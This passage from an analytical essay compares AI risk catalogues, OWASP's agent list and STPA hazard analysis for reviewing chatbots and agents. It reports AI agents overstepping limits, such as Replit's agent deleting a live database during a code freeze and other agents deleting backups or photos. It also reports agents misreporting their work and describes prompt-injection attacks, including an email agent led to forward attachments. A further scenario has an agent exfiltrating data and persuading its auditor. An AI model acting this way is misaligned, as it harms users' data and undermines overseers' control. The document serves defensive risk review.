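|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hateful, insulting, sexual, violent, self-harm, other misconduct | Psychological harm to people and damage to the agency's reputation |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial, medical | People may act on unqualified advice because it comes from a government chatbot |
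| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, policies on race and religion | The public service has to be apolitical |

The local changes include covering political content, which a commercial firm might not bother with, and defining hateful content by the characteristics that Singapore's law protects. Hateful content also has two levels, since the agency might warn a user for a discriminatory remark but ban one who calls for violence. A team can leave out tests that do not suit its application. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology skips the medical tests because it is supposed to discuss medical topics.

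GovTech tried the list on two chatbots it was about to release publicly. The team wrote 1,600 basic prompts, some in Singlish, the local form of English, and produced another 33,600 by inserting those prompts into known attack templates. The two chatbots responded quite differently. According to the paper, the tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them, and stakeholders became more confident.

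But the paper gives no scores, and the team did not run a general list alongside its own, so the pilot does not show that rewriting the list uncovered anything a general one would have missed. All twelve subcategories concern what people and chatbots write, so none covers a confidential document reaching the wrong reader or a tool deleting the wrong file. A team building an email agent would be worse off borrowing this list than starting from a general catalogue.

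### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP's LLM list already had an entry on excessive agency, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the project felt it had to "go deeper" into the security of agents. Starting in February 2025, the project published a longer catalogue of threats to agents, a guide to threat modelling and advice for developers. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, according to OWASP (2025).

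The descriptions below follow those Sotiropoulos gave in a talk the next month, *Agentic Security* (2026). The matches with the 2025 LLM list are approximate and come from comparing the two sets of definitions, not from OWASP's official mapping.

| Entry for agents | What goes wrong | Nearest entry in the 2025 LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces its task with an attacker's | Prompt injection |
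| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Excessive agency |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials that it should not have inherited | Excessive agency |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a tool, prompt or partner agent that somebody has tampered with | Supply chain |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Improper output handling |
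| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or documents affects its later work | Data and model poisoning |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or repeats messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | Misinformation |
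| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts by itself | None |

All four operations are visible here. OWASP split excessive agency into a problem with tools and a problem with credentials. It added headings for groups of agents and for agents that deviate from their intended behaviour. It restated supply chain risk, which used to centre on models and data a developer obtained in advance, to cover components an agent loads while running. It dropped unbounded consumption, although an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. This omission would be serious if OWASP meant the list to stand alone.

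Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity who served on the agent list's review board, says in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 LLM list that excessive agency is the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. So the older, general entry had directed people to the right problem, and the agent list added a clearer idea of what to change.

The list still leaves the reviewer a lot to work out. Most of its definitions involve an attacker, so a reviewer can easily overlook ordinary mistakes like the Replit deletion. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) praises both OWASP lists as accessible but says they lack detail on how attacks unfold and are difficult to turn into controls. Cisco was presenting a rival framework, but the criticism seems fair. "Tool misuse" is narrower than "excessive agency", but a reviewer still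 has to find out which tools the system can use.

### One entry worked out for three systems

Suppose a company has to apply "privacy and security", a domain in the MIT taxonomy, to an internal chatbot, a coding assistant and an agent that handles email.

A company's chatbot answers employees' questions from the staff handbook, supplier contracts and personnel files. It searches an index of these documents through an account that can open all of them, but it cannot send or change anything. The company has not trained a model, so its risk list can omit theft of training data. The list also needs no entry on harmful commands, because the chatbot has no command line. It should split privacy into leaks to other employees and leaks to the outside firm that runs the model, because access checks prevent only the first. Someone who knows search indexes would add that a deleted file can remain in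 the index. The entry on leaks to other employees would read "an employee can get a summary of a colleague's disciplinary record".

The coding assistant reads the whole project, including a file of database passwords, and the documentation of outside packages. It proposes edits and commands, which run under the developer's account once the developer approves them. The list for this system would keep the entry on harmful commands and drop the one on personnel files. The company might split the entry on leaked passwords by route, since the assistant could send them to the model's provider or copy them into code that the developer then publishes. It could also add an entry on credentials that pass from one program to another. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant whose powerful access token for GitHub, a site that stores code, leaks to a less trusted agent. An attacker then gets that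 agent to make a private project public.

The email agent can read, send and delete messages in one person's mailbox without approval. Hidden instructions endanger all three systems, but this agent can act on them directly. In a variant of the Copilot attack that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker plants a request in an email thread, asking for the full conversation and its earlier attachments. When the user later asks for a summary, the agent sends everything out. The company should also list a failure that needs no attacker, such as sending a contract to the wrong Anna.

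| System | Concrete entry | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Document chatbot | An employee can get a summary of a colleague's disciplinary record | Does the search use the employee's permissions or its own? |
| Document chatbot | The index keeps text from files that the company has deleted | How long after a deletion does the text disappear? |
| Document chatbot | Hidden text in a supplier's contract distorts answers about it | Who can add documents, and what checks do they go through? |
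| Coding assistant | The assistant sends the password file to the model's provider | Which files are closed to the assistant? |
| Coding assistant | Instructions in an outside package produce a harmful command | Does the developer see the command itself or only a description? |
| Email agent | A stranger's message makes the agent forward attachments | Can the agent write to a new address without approval? |
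| Email agent | The agent sends a contract to the wrong person | Can the user stop a message before it leaves? |

A reviewer who had only the general entry would probably ask whether the system protects personal data, and the team would say that it does. The questions in the table are harder to answer without checking the system. Their answers also depend on the deployment, such as what the search account can open, and not just on the type of system.

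### Too many lists

One objection to specialised lists is that there can be too many of them. For agents alone there are lists from OWASP, GovTech, Microsoft and several others, including *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which sorts risks by whether they arise in the tools, the model, the memory or the system as a whole. A company could spend longer choosing a list than using it. It is also unclear how finely systems should be divided into types. Moia and colleagues distinguish seven design choices in addition to their six uses. If each choice had only two options, there would be 6 × 2⁷ = 768 kinds of system, too many to maintain a separate list for each.

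The framework by Khoo and colleagues offers a way around this by assembling each list from parts. Its register ties every risk to a component of the agent, a feature of the design or a capability, such as running code or searching the internet. A team notes what its agent can do and collects the associated risks. It then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps those that reach a threshold.

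Both of the framework's worked examples are hypothetical. A research assistant that searches the web starts with 38 risks and ends with 10. A coding agent that builds and deploys simple web applications starts with 48 and ends with 25. The gap between 10 and 25 reflects differences between the agents less than it seems to, because the imagined company behind the research assistant required a likelihood of 4, while the one behind the coding agent required only 3.

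One of the 25 is "overwriting or deleting database tables or files", with the Replit case as evidence. It scores 3 for impact, which is the threshold, because the application only reaches a test environment. If the same agent worked on a live database, the score would have to rise, so the assembled list still depends on someone describing the deployment correctly. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short, but it may leave out a new kind of failure until it has happened to someone else.

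### How quickly special lists age

Microsoft has had to revise its taxonomy of AI agent failures after little more than a year. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes how the company's red team drew up the original. The team catalogued failures from attacks on Microsoft's own agents, had other groups in the company vet the results, and interviewed outside developers. It separated security failures, such as an attacker changing the agent's goal, from safety failures that harm users or society. It also separated failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias, that matter more when a system can act.

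Microsoft revised its taxonomy in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists seven new categories and reports that a year of red-teaming had confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others and found failures that nobody had anticipated. The technology had also changed. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products. An attacker can mislead them with text too small for a person to read, a kind of failure with no real precedent in the original taxonomy.

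Other gaps were avoidable. The additions include goal hijacking and compromise of the agent's supply chain, both of which had been on OWASP's list for six months. During that time, a reviewer who used only Microsoft's taxonomy had no separate heading for either. General catalogues hold up better here because a heading as broad as "security" already covers new attacks, such as one through the screen, although it doesn't identify any of them specifically.

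A list that needs revising every year is still useful if people treat it as provisional. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It tells developers to consider, for each category, whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. An organisation that has written an old edition into its procedures benefits less from the revision.

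### Keeping a link to the general list

If every company rewrites its list, a regulator can no longer compare the lists. The simplest remedy is to link each specific entry to the general entry it came from. "An employee can get a summary of a colleague's disciplinary record" would carry the label "privacy and security, MIT taxonomy" and the edition. A regulator could then gather every entry under that label from a hundred companies, while each company's reviewers worked with the concrete version. Entries that don't come from a general one would be worth collecting too, since they show gaps in the general list.

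OWASP reorders its entries between editions, so an entry's number is ambiguous without the edition. Names are not much more reliable. In slides from January 2026, Sotiropoulos calls the sixth entry for agents both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning".

Some authors already keep such links. OWASP maps its 2026 LLM list to the one for agents, and in September 2026 it publicised a mapping from its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents filters for agents and an accompanying risk taxonomy, reports how much of three OWASP lists the taxonomy covers.

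| OWASP list | Entries | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 17 | 8 (47%) |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 10 | 6 (60%) |

The four missing entries in the Top 10 for agents are supply chain vulnerabilities, communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. A company considering the filters can see at once that it needs something else for those four. Without the links, it would have to compare the definitions itself, which many companies would not do.

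Links do not make the number of entries comparable between companies. A company that splits "privacy and security" into nine entries is not three times as exposed as one that lists three, and may well have examined the subject more thoroughly. A regulator can use the links to check that both companies examined the subject, but has to read the entries to compare their exposure.

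## The case for starting from the system instead of a list

An entry in a risk catalogue names one thing that can go wrong, whether the catalogue covers all of AI or only email agents. Some failures are hard to write down as entries because every part of the system works correctly and the trouble comes from how the parts combine. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user books a private medical appointment at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent sends colleagues an email about the change that includes what the appointment is for.

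No tool malfunctioned, there was no attacker, and the user had approved the move. OWASP's list for LLM applications covers the result under "sensitive information disclosure". But to foresee the leak, a reviewer has to follow the appointment's title from the calendar through the model and into the email, and the heading doesn't include that step. A specialised list could include this leak once somebody had thought of it. But an agent with 20 tools has 20 × 19 = 380 ways to pass the output of one tool to another, before counting longer sequences, and nobody will write an entry for each.

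Safety engineers knew this problem long before AI agents existed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs detected touchdown so that software could shut off the engines at once. Engineers expected the sensors to give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not include this. The software began reading the sensors early, to even out the load on the processor. Although the sensors and the software both worked as designed, the false signal caused the software to cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

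Leveson and Thomas therefore want analysts to begin with the losses people want to prevent, and then to ask how the controls meant to prevent them could fall short. This approach is attractive because the losses and the controls are both short lists. A company can usually name the few outcomes it could not accept, and it can find out which controls it has, but nobody can name in advance all the ways a system might go wrong.

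### How STPA works

Their method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed it since 2004, and engineers use it in aviation, the car industry and defence. It has four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable. For the calendar agent, one is the loss of the user's privacy. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. An example is "a message to a colleague contains private details". The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as "messages to colleagues must not contain private details". Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning individual components in them, because an analyst who names one cause at this stage may overlook others.

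The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends control actions to the thing it controls and gets feedback from it. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. Many accidents start with a wrong process model, as when the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened.

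In the third step, the analyst goes through every control action and asks whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways:

- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

The results are called unsafe control actions. They have to include the circumstances, since an action is rarely unsafe in itself. Sending an email, for example, is unsafe if it uses information from a private event and goes to somebody outside that event.

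Finally, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why a safe one might not work as intended. In the terms of a catalogue review, a loss is roughly a harm, an unsafe control action is a failure, and the loss scenarios contain the risk sources. Most catalogues have no real counterpart to the hazard, but it is useful because it describes the last point at which the company can still act to prevent the loss.

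*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes two older methods that are much more common in industry. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works up from the parts, asking how each component could fail and what would follow, then scores each failure for severity, frequency and the chance of detecting it. In fault tree analysis (FTA), the analyst works down from an accident, splitting it into combinations of events joined by "and" and "or" until reaching basic events. An analyst using FMEA on the lander would have asked what happens if a leg sensor breaks, but no sensor broke. A fault tree could have contained "software receives a false landing signal", but only if the analyst had already thought of it. Leveson and Thomas also object that both methods usually attach probabilities to failures,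 which makes sense for a valve that wears out but not for software that does the same wrong thing every time.

### The Replit deletion, with hindsight

Applying STPA to the Replit deletion now can only illustrate the method, since anyone who already knows the cause can steer the analysis towards it. The loss is that a customer's business records disappear. One hazard is that development work can alter live records, and the matching constraint is that development work must not alter them. The control structure has three main controllers.

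| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent and the platform | Sets permissions, connects the databases | Logs and complaints |
| The user | The agent and the project | Gives instructions, declares a freeze, orders a rollback | The agent's reports, the look of the application |
| The agent | The code and the database | Edits code, runs tests, changes the database | Test results, query results, error messages |

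The table already shows why nothing enforced the freeze, since the order goes only from the user to the agent. Much of what the user knows about the database also comes from the agent, which the user is trying to control.

Two of the agent's control actions, "run the tests" and "change the database", give these unsafe control actions:

| | Run the tests | Change the database |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent reports that a feature works without having tested it | The agent omits a change that the new code needs, and the live application fails |
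| Given | The tests overwrite or clear tables that hold customers' records | The agent deletes live records during a freeze |
| Wrong time or order | The tests start before anyone has saved a copy of the data | The agent alters a table while the live application still runs the old code |
| Wrong duration | A test run stops before it has restored the records it changed | The agent stops halfway through moving records to a new table |

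The actual deletion belongs in the right-hand column, but the left-hand column is more instructive because hardly anyone would list running the tests as a dangerous action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets out four questions for building loss scenarios, and each suggests a way that running a test could clear a customer's records.

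1. Could the agent do it with correct information? Yes, if the task seems to require it and the freeze is just one sentence among many instructions.
2. Could wrong information lead to it? Yes, if a query comes back empty and the agent treats the table as unused.
3. Could a sound command go astray on the way? Yes, if the agent means to clear test data and the platform applies the command to live data.
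4. Could the command arrive correctly and have an unexpected effect? Yes, if deleting one record automatically deletes others linked to it.

To answer the third question, the analyst has to find out which database the tests use. Before the fix, applications used "a single database for both development and live customer data", according to Replit's announcement, which the news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces. So any test that wrote to the database wrote to the customers' data, even if the agent behaved perfectly.

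The constraint leads directly to the remedy that Replit introduced after the deletion, which was to separate the databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data from a copy that it cannot change. These controls work regardless of the agent's reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation would be difficult to turn into a safeguard, and a separate database makes it much less important.

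The same procedure works for the user's control actions. Not ordering a rollback is unsafe, and a user may not order one because the agent has wrongly reported that it will fail. The Stack reported that Masad had promised a "one-click restore" in a post, but this helps only users who believe it will work. It would make sense for the platform to also show users directly which saved states it can restore.

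This illustration has a serious weakness, because an analyst who assumed the usual arrangement would have drawn two databases, and the third question would then have revealed nothing. A Replit engineer could have checked, but a customer reviewing the product from outside might not have known to ask. STPA requires someone to draw the connection between the tests and the data, but can't guarantee that they draw it correctly.

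### STPA inside AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, June 2025) applies the method to a scenario from earlier safety research. An AI company lets a language-model agent run experiments on confidential code without knowing how far to trust it. Other models monitor the agent's work, and a human auditor checks whatever looks suspicious. Mylius lists six losses, draws the control structure, and concentrates on the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data out of the company. He then works out causes for four unsafe control actions.

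| Unsafe control action | Why it might happen |
|---|---|
| Staff shut the system down too late | The company wants the research finished, and its security staff lack the authority to insist |
| A reset of the agent's memory does not work | The reset has a bug, and nothing checks that it succeeded |
| The auditor approves malicious work | The agent's messages reach the auditor and persuade him or her |

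A reviewer working from a list of model failures could easily miss the first of these, because it needs no fault in the model or the software. Mylius says the analysis brought out factors that the original safety argument had left implicit, but that argument was a sketch and was not meant to be complete. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The exercise shows that STPA can be applied to this kind of system, but not whether it finds more than a catalogue would, because he did not have anyone review the scenario with one.

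Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Two of their eight hazards resemble the Replit case. In one, the agent has more permissions than its task requires. In the other, the way the company has deployed the agent prevents a safe rollback. They also found that a safety team may correctly decide to stop an agent but act too late, because the alert sat in a queue or the shutdown took too long to approve. One of their sources, OpenAI's published account of its monitoring, mentions a 30-minute delay before review, during which a coding agent can do a great deal.

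Carlucci and colleagues also used a second method to look for harm from ordinary variation when all the controls work as designed. Using it, they noted that a human reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation alongside its code, so even a careful reviewer may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. This is plausible, but they had no operational data and say they haven't confirmed that any of their hazards occur in practice.

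### An experiment with 21 students

Leveson and Thomas, the inventors of STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Leveson describes the systems approach as "orders of magnitude less expensive" in her slides for a talk, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024).

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more neutral test at the University of Stuttgart in autumn 2014. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven and trained each group for two hours in each of three methods, FTA, FMEA and STPA. The groups then analysed the software of a train-door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-warning system, with two hours for each. Each group used a different method on each system and wrote a joint list of safety requirements every time. The averages were as follows.

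| | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Share of all types of requirement found | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no independent list of what could go wrong, so they calculated the first row, which they call recall, by dividing each method's requirements by the total from all three. It doesn't measure the share of failures that a review named in advance. The three averages add up to exactly 1, so the total must count duplicates separately, unless no two groups ever wrote down the same requirement, which is hard to believe. The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists. STPA's were about 36% longer than FMEA's and nearly twice as long as FTA's, but the figures don't show whether the additional requirements mattered, and they can't test the claim that STPA finds everything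 the other methods find.

The experiment supports neither side very well on effort. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and 32% longer than FTA, so it was far from taking orders of magnitude less effort. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that the older methods are more efficient, but they measured efficiency by time alone. Dividing the first row by the hours spent gives about 0.23 for STPA, 0.21 for FMEA and 0.16 for FTA, so the students who used STPA wrote down slightly more per hour. They were also close to the two-hour limit and might have continued with more time.

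The experiment produced only three lists per method, from students with little experience of safety analysis, and none of the systems was an AI agent. Most importantly, no group worked from a risk catalogue. FTA and FMEA also begin with a description of the system, so STPA outperforming them doesn't show whether a company should stop using its catalogue.

### Time, judgement and knowledge of AI

The usual complaint about hazard analysis in practice is that it is slow. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who build complex systems, advise on them or teach the subject. One had tried a new hazard analysis method at a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that as soon as a team finishes reviewing its work, it has to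 start again because the product has changed. This repetition will be worse for an agent that gets new tools every month.

Mylius replies that a company can start with the one loss it fears most and reuse parts of the analysis for later products. He also points to a small pilot at Google that needed only two part-time engineers. His reply seems reasonable, although he concedes that even a narrow analysis needs a detailed control structure. The first diagram therefore takes a lot of work, and later ones should take less.

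Language models could take over some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to STPA and presents a tool that uses a language model to do the analysis. The paper then applies STPA to tools of this kind and finds new hazards, such as a doctored system description that steers the results, or a report released with unresolved errors. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to propose loss scenarios and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

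STPA's dependence on judgement is harder to remove. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They defend the method because it records these judgements for others to check. If a diagram shows one database where there should be two, for example, anyone who knows the platform can correct it. But two STPA analysts may have little in common to compare, whereas reviewers who use the same catalogue share its headings.

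The objection that matters most for AI is that STPA relies on the analyst to answer the questions it raises. To work out what happens if a check fails, for example, somebody has to know how language models fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six failures that arise when several agents work together. For instance, agents built on similar models can all go wrong on the same input, and agents can reinforce one another's mistakes instead of catching them. An engineer who didn't know this might draw a second agent as an independent check on the first, which would make the system look safer in the diagram than it is. The same engineer would have no reason to suspect that giving a chatbot harmless documents can make its answers less safe, as An and colleagues found. A good list can pass on this knowledge with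 little effort.

An analysis can also draw the system's boundary too tightly. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning and found that most modelled only the system in operation, although the causes of a failure may lie earlier, in the data or the training. Their extended version, DeepSTPA, brings more causes into view by adding the stages of development and the layers inside a model to the diagram. They demonstrate it on automatic emergency braking. But a company that uses a rented model to answer questions from its documents can't inspect the training data or the layers, so its diagram would be much bigger and include parts it couldn't fill in.

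### Using a list on a diagram

Most people who use STPA on AI would keep the other methods. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using it alongside tests of the model. In the process Mylius describes, the analyst uses known threats and risk areas to help define the hazards, uses test results to inform the process models, and then uses the loss scenarios to find where the threat descriptions need updating.

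A practical way to review an agent would be to agree on the losses and draw the control structure first, then go through a catalogue and ask where on the diagram each entry could happen. "Prompt injection" could happen at any arrow that carries text from outside. "Monoculture collapse", Reid and colleagues' name for similar agents failing together, could happen wherever one agent checks another. If an entry has no place on the diagram, either it doesn't apply or the diagram is missing something, and the reviewer would need to find out which before striking it out. This order probably works better than starting with the list, because a reviewer who already has ten headings may draw only the parts of the system that those headings bring to mind. But this is a guess, since none of these studies compared the two orders.

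The effort put into the analysis should depend on what the system can do. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours has a very simple control structure, so a specialised list is probably enough. The case for a diagram is much stronger once a system can delete records or write to strangers.

Doshi and colleagues also turn the results into rules that software can enforce. For the calendar agent, they derive two requirements. Emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user authorises sharing it, and everyone invited must hear of the change promptly. They restate these as rules for the tools. The email tool must not receive data that is private from the recipient, and each change to an event must lead to one email per attendee. Software outside the agent would check every tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user, so compliance would no longer depend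 on the agent's judgement.

They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for ways to break a requirement. Without the rules, it quickly found a leak like the one about the medical appointment. With the rules, it found none among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The test used a model of an agent, and the software to enforce the rules on a real one had not yet been built. The rules also depend on somebody deciding which data to label as private. A catalogue's categories of sensitive information would be a good place to start.

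## Do the categories fit what goes wrong?

Going through a catalogue entry by entry helps a reviewer only if the catalogue has categories for the ways the system fails. Critics often say that general catalogues lack these categories, especially for newer systems such as agents. The strongest evidence against this criticism comes from Kumar and colleagues, who found full coverage when they matched the Agent Incident Registry with OWASP's ten categories for agents.

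### How the registry reached full coverage

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, companies' own disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. They collected 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Each event in the registry needed a source the researchers could open and a direct quotation showing what had happened or been demonstrated. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source. One person assigned or settled the original labels. A second person checked every record but could see those labels, so there is no figure for how often two people would independently choose the same ones.

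The researchers wrote a rule for each OWASP category, stating what the source has to show for an event to match it. Of the 451 events within the list's scope, 271 kept at least one category that the curator had assigned earlier, 175 were categorised by the rules alone, and the researchers overrode the rules in the other 5. They rightly warn against reading too much into full coverage.

The same team collected the events, wrote the rules and applied them. If an event had fitted no category, the team could have reworded a rule to make it fit. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but only having other people code new events would rule it out.

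The categories are also very broad. Under the team's rules, Tool Misuse covers harm an agent does within its privileges, Rogue Agents covers harm outside its authorised scope, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation applies when a person acts on the agent's wrong answer. It is hard to think of a harmful act by an agent that falls outside all three, and most of the events received more than one category.

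Finally, Kumar and colleagues fixed the scope in advance. The registry includes only events that involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval or delegated authority, which is also the subject of OWASP's list. It leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output, disputes over training data, and classifiers that decide eligibility. Setting aside the 36 other events, most of which involved systems such as vehicles and robots, is fair to OWASP, whose list is for software agents, but a company reviewing a warehouse robot would get little help from that list. The boundary isn't very sharp either. Only 441 of the registry's events concern generative AI, so at least ten of the 451 events with a category concern something else.

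Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they declare as a conflict of interest relevant to how they collected and coded the events. They record the reason for every assignment, so readers can check the coding.

### Categories built from incidents

A somewhat better test of fit is to build the categories from one set of incidents and try them on others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched two public databases, which together hold 3,754 records, and kept 695 incidents involving agents, a term they defined loosely enough to include chatbots and smart speakers. Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in a random sample of 200 of these incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes.

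They then drew 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted one of the 12 modes. This is better evidence than the registry's, because these incidents had played no part in shaping the categories. But the sample is small. Even if 12% of the missed incidents needed a new category, a sample of 23 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. The researchers had also excluded any incident that did not arise between an agent and the people who used or encountered it, which again made it easier for the categories to fit.

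All 12 modes occur both in systems that act only with a user present and in systems that work by themselves, but incidents within a mode can be very different.

| Failure mode | Example with little autonomy | Example with more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | An Alexa speaker played loud music in an empty home at 2 a.m. until police unplugged it | Replit's agent deleted a live database during a freeze |
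| Limited visibility | An Alexa speaker recorded a private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee | Claude Cowork, tidying a desktop, removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs |
| No timely intervention | Apple Intelligence announced the result of a darts final before it had taken place | A Cursor coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
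| Boundary violation | An image generator, asked for a more professional headshot, lightened an Asian student's skin | OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy doesn't need replacing as agents do more, since only the form of each failure changes. A stable taxonomy is useful for keeping statistics, but less useful to a reviewer, who has to anticipate the form. Someone who had learned about insufficient control from the case of the speaker in the empty home would have had little reason to ask about Replit's database.

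### A taxonomy with nowhere to put broken models

Categories are sometimes missing. Rao and colleagues extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the risk sections of model cards and sorted them by two taxonomies. One was Google DeepMind's six-category taxonomy, and the other was the MIT taxonomy, which builds on it and adds a category for system failures. The language model GPT-4o classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks, the results agreed with a person's labels 84% of the time.

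Many developers simply warned that their model made errors or handled some inputs badly. DeepMind's taxonomy has no category for this. Risks without a clear place all went under representation and toxicity, which held over 62% of the total. Under the MIT taxonomy, the closest category, discrimination and toxicity, held 44%, which is 18 percentage points lower, or about 500 fewer risks. System failures held 37%. Someone who saw only the DeepMind results would have thought that developers worried mostly about offensive or biased output, when more than a third of their warnings were about models that don't work properly.

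A coverage figure would not have revealed the problem, because every risk ended up in some category and coverage was 100% by the usual count. This is a good reason to distrust high coverage whenever the person or program sorting the risks can't easily answer "none of these".

The extra MIT category corrects the statistics, but it is hardly more useful to a reviewer. Nearly all its risks fall under one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness", which holds 35% of the catalogue. That subdomain covers both a model that struggles with long texts and, in the AI Incident Database, the Replit deletion.

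### Lists that leave things out on purpose

A catalogue can be very detailed and still have large gaps. The taxonomy behind the *SingGuard-NSFA* filters has 185 narrowly defined variants of risk, but it misses 2 of the 10 entries in OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications and 9 of the 17 in OWASP's longer list of threats to agents.

The developers, at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, wanted a filter that could check text in about 50 milliseconds. They therefore included only risks that are visible in a single user request or a single response. This rules out three groups of threats:

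- failures that spread through several agents, or messages that corrupt the communication between them;
- weaknesses in how a company builds and runs the system, such as poor isolation, missing audit logs or a compromised supplier;
- limits of the model itself, such as false statements that it makes up.

The two missing entries in the LLM list are supply chain and misinformation. Misinformation is the more worrying omission because it ranked high in the incident data behind OWASP's 2026 edition.

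It makes sense for a filter's taxonomy to cover only what the filter can detect, and the developers say clearly what they left out. But a company that used this taxonomy as its whole list of risks would miss those that the messages don't reveal. For example, a user's request to fix a bug and the agent's reply that it will run the tests both look harmless, because neither mentions that the tests use the live database.

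Coverage figures for tests have a similar limit. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares a set of test attacks with 25 OWASP categories and finds 11 represented and three partly covered. A category counts as represented if the set contains one attack that belongs to it, and the paper describes this as "presence rather than exhaustive coverage". The figures are not directly comparable with Ant Group's, because the 25 categories include a 15-entry edition of OWASP's longer agent list, while Ant Group used a 17-entry edition.

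### Groups of agents

Missing categories should be most evident where several agents work together, since most lists predate such systems. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. OWASP's work on agents had the best coverage, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats and direct, specific countermeasures for 14.5%.

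In one of their threats, an approval screen reads "Update customer record", and the person approves it without learning that the agent is about to change a production database directly. With several agents, the screen may show the first agent's intended action but not that it will trigger a payment by another. OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation can cover this, but a reviewer who reads that heading may well think of a chatbot that manipulates people through conversation and never check the wording of the approval button.

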